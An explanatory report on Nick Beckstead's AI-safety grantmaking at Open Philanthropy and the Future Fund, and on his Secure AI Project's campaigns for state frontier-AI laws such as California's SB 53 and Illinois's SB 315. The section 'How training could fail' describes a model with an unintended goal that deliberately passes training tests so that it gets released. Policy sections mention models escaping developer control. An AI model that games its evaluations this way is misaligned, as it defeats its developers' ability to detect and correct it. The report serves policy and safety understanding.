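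Beckstead, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy still gave it $500,000, because the three weren't sure of their own judgement and hardly anyone else worked on AI risk full time. MIRI had also described the problem of misalignment in depth as early as 2001, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. But the three worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

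A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, a large part of the reason was that one outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling uncertainty about mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical on balance, but thought MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

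This resembles the expected-value reasoning in Beckstead's dissertation. But nobody could measure the chance of success or what success would be worth, and a single enthusiastic reviewer did much to turn a $500,000 grant into one of $3.75 million. The advisers' warning looks right in hindsight, because deep learning has driven nearly all the progress in AI since then.

Beckstead also investigated four grants, totaling $9.42 million, to Redwood Research. It was then a new institute working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Open Philanthropy published little explanation beyond that description, so outsiders can't follow the argument for these grants step by step, as they can for MIRI's first $500,000.

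The other two grants were small. Open Philanthropy gave Dewey, who had left its staff, $175,000 for an alignment project meant to help junior researchers see how they could contribute. It also gave $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with global catastrophic risks, mainly to run a call for technical research on AI risk.

Each of the eight grants was mostly for technical work, although Beckstead had said that strategy needed more people. The two may be consistent, because if hardly anyone was doing good work on strategy, a grantmaker would have had little to fund there.

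### How training could fail

Beckstead set out the technical problem most clearly in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which had a January 2022 deadline. He and Asya Bergal wrote its opening, speaking only for themselves. They thought it plausible that later this century AI would do most productive work more cheaply than people. They imagined developers training a very capable neural network by having people score its behaviour, so that it learns to do whatever scores well.

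Several things could go wrong. The consequences of some actions are too complicated or too slow for people to judge, so the scores may reward the wrong behaviour. A system that has learned an undesirable goal, and that understands people and how they are training it, might deliberately do things that only look good. Even if the scores are accurate and the system behaves well throughout training, it might pursue an unintended goal just as competently in a new situation.

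The hardest case is a system that has the wrong goal and deliberately behaves well in training so that its developers will release it, after which it can pursue that goal more effectively. More testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system would deliberately pass those tests too.

Beckstead and Bergal also explained that companies and armed forces have a reason to deploy AI systems they aren't sure are safe if safe ones cost more or take longer to build. Open Philanthropy therefore looked for research that would make safety easier to achieve. It invited projects to measure the risks, help people judge difficult tasks, work out what happens inside neural networks, and make AI systems truthful. Applicants could request up to $1 million per project over two years. Beckstead was running a different fund by the time Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects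 Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) put the total awarded at about $14.5 million.

### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied most of the money for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with Beckstead as chief executive. The Future Fund (2022) planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, and thought it could give up to $1 billion. Its main goal for the year was to test ways of giving that would still work on a much larger scale.

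By mid-June, the Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Beckstead's team regarded AI as the development most likely to change humanity's course this century, and AI accounted for 76 of the grants, more than any other area. But it received only $20 million, less than biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). Many of the AI grants were small because they paid for a student's summer of study or a researcher's change of career.

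The team was keenest on regranting. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and set aside over $100 million for them and for others who could only recommend grants. The regrantors proposed projects, which Beckstead's staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved within 72 hours. The aim was for well-connected people to spot opportunities that a small staff would miss. One regrantor found a law student's paper on biological weapons and got the student's grant approved within a day, in time for the student to turn down a law firm.

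Regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million by June, including $11 million for AI. The largest AI example was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model. Another grant of up to $490,000 paid for a summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

An open call for applications worked less well. It drew over 1,700 proposals, of which the fund accepted 69, and took more than twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting. The fund had hoped to attract technology founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the promising applicants already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism community.

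Regranting was very different from the MIRI review, in which one staff member spent 100 hours on a research agenda before a grant of $500,000. The staff thought that most regrants were opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of them, by value, on their own judgement. Those are encouraging signs about how the fund found projects, but in June it was too early to know whether the projects had done any good.

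### A prize for changing his mind

In September 2022 the fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead wrote in the announcement that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow", or might need even more of the fund's focus. The answer would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He gave his own odds, which his colleagues and funders didn't necessarily share, and set thresholds for the main prizes.

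| Claim | Beckstead's odds | Change needed for $500,000 | Change needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control leads to an existential catastrophe | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None offered |

To define AGI, Beckstead imagined a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI would count as AGI if it transformed the economy, or the world in some other way, as much as such programs would. In *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, he clarified that if a person used AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity, the AI would not count as AGI. If an AI system formed the intention itself and released the virus without human direction, it probably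 would, even if it couldn't yet do everybody's job.

Beckstead's 15 per cent estimate drew on an analysis by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had split the argument for catastrophe into premises and given each a probability. Beckstead found these reasonable, though he thought Carlsmith's final figure was perhaps somewhat low.

He had several reasons for the dates. He believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do, and he expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades. He was less sure that this would continue for many decades, so he gave earlier decades more weight. He was also extremely unsure how much computing AGI would need, with possibilities ranging from about as much as a human brain uses up to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution needed to produce brains.

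He checked this against a simpler method, which assumes that AGI has an unknown chance of being achieved each year and lowers the estimate of that chance with each year that it isn't. One version, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Recent progress in deep learning impressed Beckstead enough that he wouldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had changed his view much.

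Many readers doubted the prize would work. Some thought three months was too short to develop a new view of the subject. Others complained that Beckstead had cited reports from Open Philanthropy without explaining why expert criticism of them hadn't persuaded him. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for instance, had put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Davidson replied that the reviewers had been more positive overall than the critics suggested.

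The thresholds also gave anyone with good evidence on both sides an incentive to publish the evidence for only one side, because evidence that cancelled out would win nothing. One reader proposed paying in proportion to any change in the odds. Another answered that small changes are worth much less than they seem, because they rarely alter a decision and improve it only slightly when they do. Beckstead said he had kept the rules simple so that people would understand them.

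A more serious problem was that the main prizes could have helped the fund decide how worried to be, but not what to do about it. Beckstead had once ranked causes partly by how much anyone could do about them, but nobody could win a main prize by showing that work on AI risk was ineffective, or that some kinds of it were far better than others. None of the main prize questions covered concentration of power either, even though the announcement listed it beside loss of control as one of the two great dangers.

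### What his odds add up to

Beckstead's 15 per cent applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and he didn't say how likely that was. He did say that AGI was about twice as likely to arrive at the beginning of the period up to 2100 as at the end, with a long tail afterwards. The chance of AGI by 2070 can be roughly estimated from this, but the estimate is not Beckstead's own.

Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls in a straight line from 2d in late 2022 to d at the start of 2100, just over 77 years later. The average is 1.5d a year, and the total must come to 60 per cent, so

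77 × 1.5d ≈ 60%, which gives d ≈ 0.52%

The yearly chance therefore starts at just over 1 per cent and falls by half. Adding up the years gives about 20 per cent by 2043, which matches the figure Beckstead published, and about 41 per cent by 2070. The chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and that loss of control then leads to an existential catastrophe is

0.41 × 0.15 ≈ 6%

This leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070 and any catastrophe caused by people who use AI to seize power. If the dates stayed the same, an entrant who won $500,000 by changing the 15 per cent figure would have moved the result to about 3 or 14 per cent. Even the lower figure is far too large to dismiss as a tiny probability.

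The dates now look too late. Beckstead published them two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the same straight line gives only about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Progress since then has been much faster than such an even spread over the century would suggest. An earlier date would raise the 6 per cent, unless people also learned to keep such systems under control.

### The collapse

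FTX failed in November 2022, while the contest was still open, and the whole Future Fund team resigned. In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded them. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms", but said they didn't yet know everything that had happened. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

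They also warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to. Some recipients had changed careers or started organisations relying on that money. The five offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity and apologised for the situation. Beckstead added a note to the prize announcement saying the fund was very unlikely to pay out.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the following year, again looking for new ideas about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. It divided $225,000 among six winning entries (Open Philanthropy, 2023), while the Future Fund had offered $500,000 for a single prize.

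## What does his organisation want the law to require of AI developers?

After the Future Fund collapsed, Beckstead moved from funding AI safety research to working on AI law, as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofit is best known for a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The co-sponsorship doesn't show that Beckstead worked on the bill himself. The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* discusses the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

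### The Secure AI Project

In February 2025 Beckstead described the Secure AI Project as recently founded. He says it promotes "pragmatic policies to reduce risks of severe harm from advanced AI". Scott Wisor, its policy director, argues for particular bills at hearings and in the press, so most of the detailed arguments are in his words rather than Beckstead's.

The project mainly wants the law to make AI companies publish their safety and security plans. Mowshowitz (2025) recommended the project to donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writing that its staff "pay attention to detail" and get results. He isn't neutral, since he has consulted for the project and worked with it.

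Mowshowitz also helped to evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the project's funders. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $383,000 for the project from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Of that, $331,000 came from the panel Mowshowitz sat on. The project had already been awarded $520,000 through the same process, and under the fund's rules it received only the larger grant.

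### What California requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest example of what the project wants. The project co-sponsored it with two other advocacy groups, Encode AI and Economic Security California Action. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by championing it while a legislator carries it. Democratic state senator Scott Wiener carried SB 53.

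The bill was much smaller at first, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to an analysis by the California Senate. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May 2025 (California Legislature, 2025). Wiener added the main duties on developers only in July, following the advice of a group of experts that Newsom had convened (Encode AI, 2025). The unanimous vote therefore doesn't show that every senator who voted supported those duties.

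The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large" frontier developers and must meet additional requirements.

A large developer must publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do if the risk is too high, how it protects the model from theft, and who in the company checks that this happens. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers help with biological and other weapons, crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers'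 control.

The company must then follow its framework. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Companies may not punish employees who work on safety for reporting a serious danger, and large developers must let those employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

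In September 2025 lawmakers weakened several of these duties. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes:

| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Contractors removed |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
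| Some types of safety incident | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Allowed if made reasonably and in good faith |

Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Encode told CalMatters, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that Newsom's office had helped shape the final version. Newsom signed it on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office said the law was good for innovation and public safety.

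The cuts matter most for loss of control. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, and the public no longer has a right to see the risk assessment for that period. The company may not have to report that a model was stolen or escaped its control unless somebody is hurt, even though a harmless escape is the kind of warning a regulator would most want.

The smaller penalty is also a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion. The law probably works more through embarrassment, and through employees who know what their company has promised, than through fines. It is still an improvement on a voluntary promise, which a company could break without penalty under this law.

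SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its clearest result that year was that other states copied it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with comprehensive laws built on the same template. There is less evidence that the law has made AI safer. Wisor told Illinois senators that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Such reports give lawmakers something specific to act on, but companies had begun publishing similar findings before SB 53 required them to.

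### Illinois brings back the auditor

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits of large AI developers, an idea that California had dropped. It is the first American law to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying.

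Wisor argued for this mainly because companies currently "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*), whereas an auditor would check whether they were keeping their safety commitments. He also told a House committee that setting "rules of the road" for AI was one of the most important issues of the session, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026).

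*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Wisor said model capabilities double every four months. There is no single scale for capability, so he was probably referring to the length of the tasks that models can complete. His point was that the technology is moving faster than legislatures usually do.

Opponents concentrated on the audits. Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, testified that there were no recognised standards for such audits, although companies could be fined up to $3 million. It added that neither companies nor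 auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

In The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, Wisor answered that small firms specialising in testing AI and large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG could do the work. Lawmakers also amended the bill to say who may carry out an audit and what it must cover, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert lists the Secure AI Project among those whose recommendations shaped the amendments, along with Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency.

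This answers the complaint that nobody could do the audits, but only because the audits are fairly modest. An accounting firm can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests would detect a dangerous model is much harder, and the shortage of experts and standards matters for that task. Auditors also have a reason not to upset the developer, because it hires them.

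By December 2026, outside audits were harder to dismiss as premature. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, a year before the Illinois deadline.

Illinois also gives companies 72 hours to report incidents to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, compared with 15 days in California. But Illinois exempts some safety reports and audit material from its freedom of information law. Supporters say this protects trade secrets and cybersecurity, and critics object that the public won't see the results.

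The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52–5, and the state had enacted it by mid-July. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had opposed California's approach in 2025, saying the country needed national rules, but now welcomed the state laws as a "de facto nationwide approach" until Congress acted. Fortune (2026) reports that Republicans joined Democrats in voting for the bill despite a threat from President Trump, who wanted states to stay out of AI regulation.

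### The campaigns in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

The project had less success in three states with Republican legislatures. Working with Encode, it backed Republican-sponsored bills there that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans.

Utah's HB 286, introduced by Representative Doug Fiefia, covered child protection as well as public safety. It would have made companies publish their plans and report problems to the state, with large fines if they didn't. The Trump administration had hinted that it would leave state laws on child safety alone. But according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026), the White House sent Utah lawmakers a short memo on 15 February opposing the bill as "unfixable".

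A House committee had passed HB 286 unanimously, but the bill died soon after the White House intervened. State senator Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary election, told Future Caucus he was glad. He was sceptical of anyone "trying to scare society into regulations", and noted that the bill went beyond child safety to cover whistleblowers and public disclosure of risks. But in a letter to Trump quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), fifty Republican state lawmakers objected to officials pressing states to abandon such bills and said that state laws were consistent with conservative principles.

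The White House also called Tennessee lawmakers about their bill, as Mitchell reports in *White House Pressures Lawmakers in Missouri, Tennessee on AI Safeguard Bills*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the bills in Tennessee and Nebraska had "originally" mirrored the laws in California and New York, which suggests that lawmakers had changed them by April. A White House official told Axios that the administration wanted to work with states on a national framework. As of July, neither Tennessee nor Nebraska was on Davis Wright Tremaine's list of states with comprehensive frontier laws. Nebraska did pass a chatbot law that year, but it covers how chatbots deal with people rather than developers' plans for preventing catastrophes.

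The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, investigated who was behind the three campaigns. Its article *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* found that in Utah the project had hired a former Republican speaker of the state House as a lobbyist. One of the project's co-founders and one of its analysts had also registered to lobby. The project helped Encode commission a poll in support of the bill, and Encode cited the results in mass text messages to voters. Encode, not the project, gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign shortly before he introduced the bill.

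The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Nebraska and Tennessee. The two groups hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other, shortly before a Republican introduced the bill there. By mid-March they had together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state. In Tennessee they also registered lobbyists before the bill appeared, and ran a public campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

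The newspaper tries to connect the project with the left by pointing out that Beckstead spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor. Another senior staff member, Howie Lempel, also worked there, and one analyst used to work for a Democratic senator. The newspaper also says that the project does not disclose its donors.

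A spokesman for the project replied that it was proud to support legislators from both parties, that the public overwhelmingly wanted "responsible guardrails on AI", and that much of the interest came from elected officials who approached the group. Wisor said that 91 per cent of Republicans and 91 per cent of Democrats supported the Utah bill.

The newspaper makes a good case that the campaigns were coordinated and that the groups were involved before the bills appeared, but its evidence on money is weaker. Beckstead's old job doesn't show that Moskovitz pays for his new organisation, and the one large grant on public record came from Tallinn, who also funds Encode. The sponsors may also have had their own reasons, even if the groups lobbied early. Fiefia, who works for a cloud computing and AI company, has said he realised that big technology companies cared more about profit than about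 "doing right for the human race". Wisor's polling figures also need some caution, because supporters of the bill paid for polling on it, and people may like the idea of a safety law without having heard the arguments against it.

### Too many rules, or too few?

Critics in the technology industry say that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow, especially for startups. Kudon warned that small companies would spend scarce money on lawyers and lobbyists. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected more broadly to SB 53, arguing that states should target harmful uses of AI and leave decisions about how to build it to technologists.

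The revenue threshold answers much of the complaint about cost, because a company with $20 million in sales doesn't need to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million would soon not be much money for an AI company, and that a small firm adapting someone else's large model might count as a frontier developer. The second worry deserves a clearer answer, because frontier developers of any size must report incidents, although this is a much lighter burden than an annual audit.

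State laws are also less of a patchwork than critics feared, since California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and thresholds. California and Illinois both prevent cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier AI. Kudon's best point is that Illinois departed from the other two states' laws by adding audits. If each new state adds another requirement, the laws will gradually diverge.

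McCune's approach would work for some harms, such as fraud, where a court can punish the person responsible. It would work badly for a catastrophe, which no penalty can undo, or for harm caused by a model that acts without anyone directing it.

Other critics think these laws require too little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that transparency, testing and auditing should be seen as "foundational safeguards" rather than the most society can ask for. He supported SB 315 as what was politically achievable, but worried that modest standards might become permanent.

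The more serious criticism of the project's approach is that SB 53 lets a developer decide for itself how much risk is acceptable and write its own framework. A developer can comply and still release a dangerous model, provided it follows its framework. An honest company that makes demanding promises also takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Publishing the frameworks helps, because outsiders can compare them and criticise the weak ones, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

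Three federal proposals would create that power. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Hashim and his colleagues say the MONITOR Act goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would also fill one of the gaps in SB 53 by requiring developers to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

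None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Secure AI Project could therefore support a federal regulator without giving up what it has won in California and Illinois, but its state work doesn't show whether it wants the government to be able to block a model. Its industry allies may want something different. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and SB 315, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's draft federal bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later.
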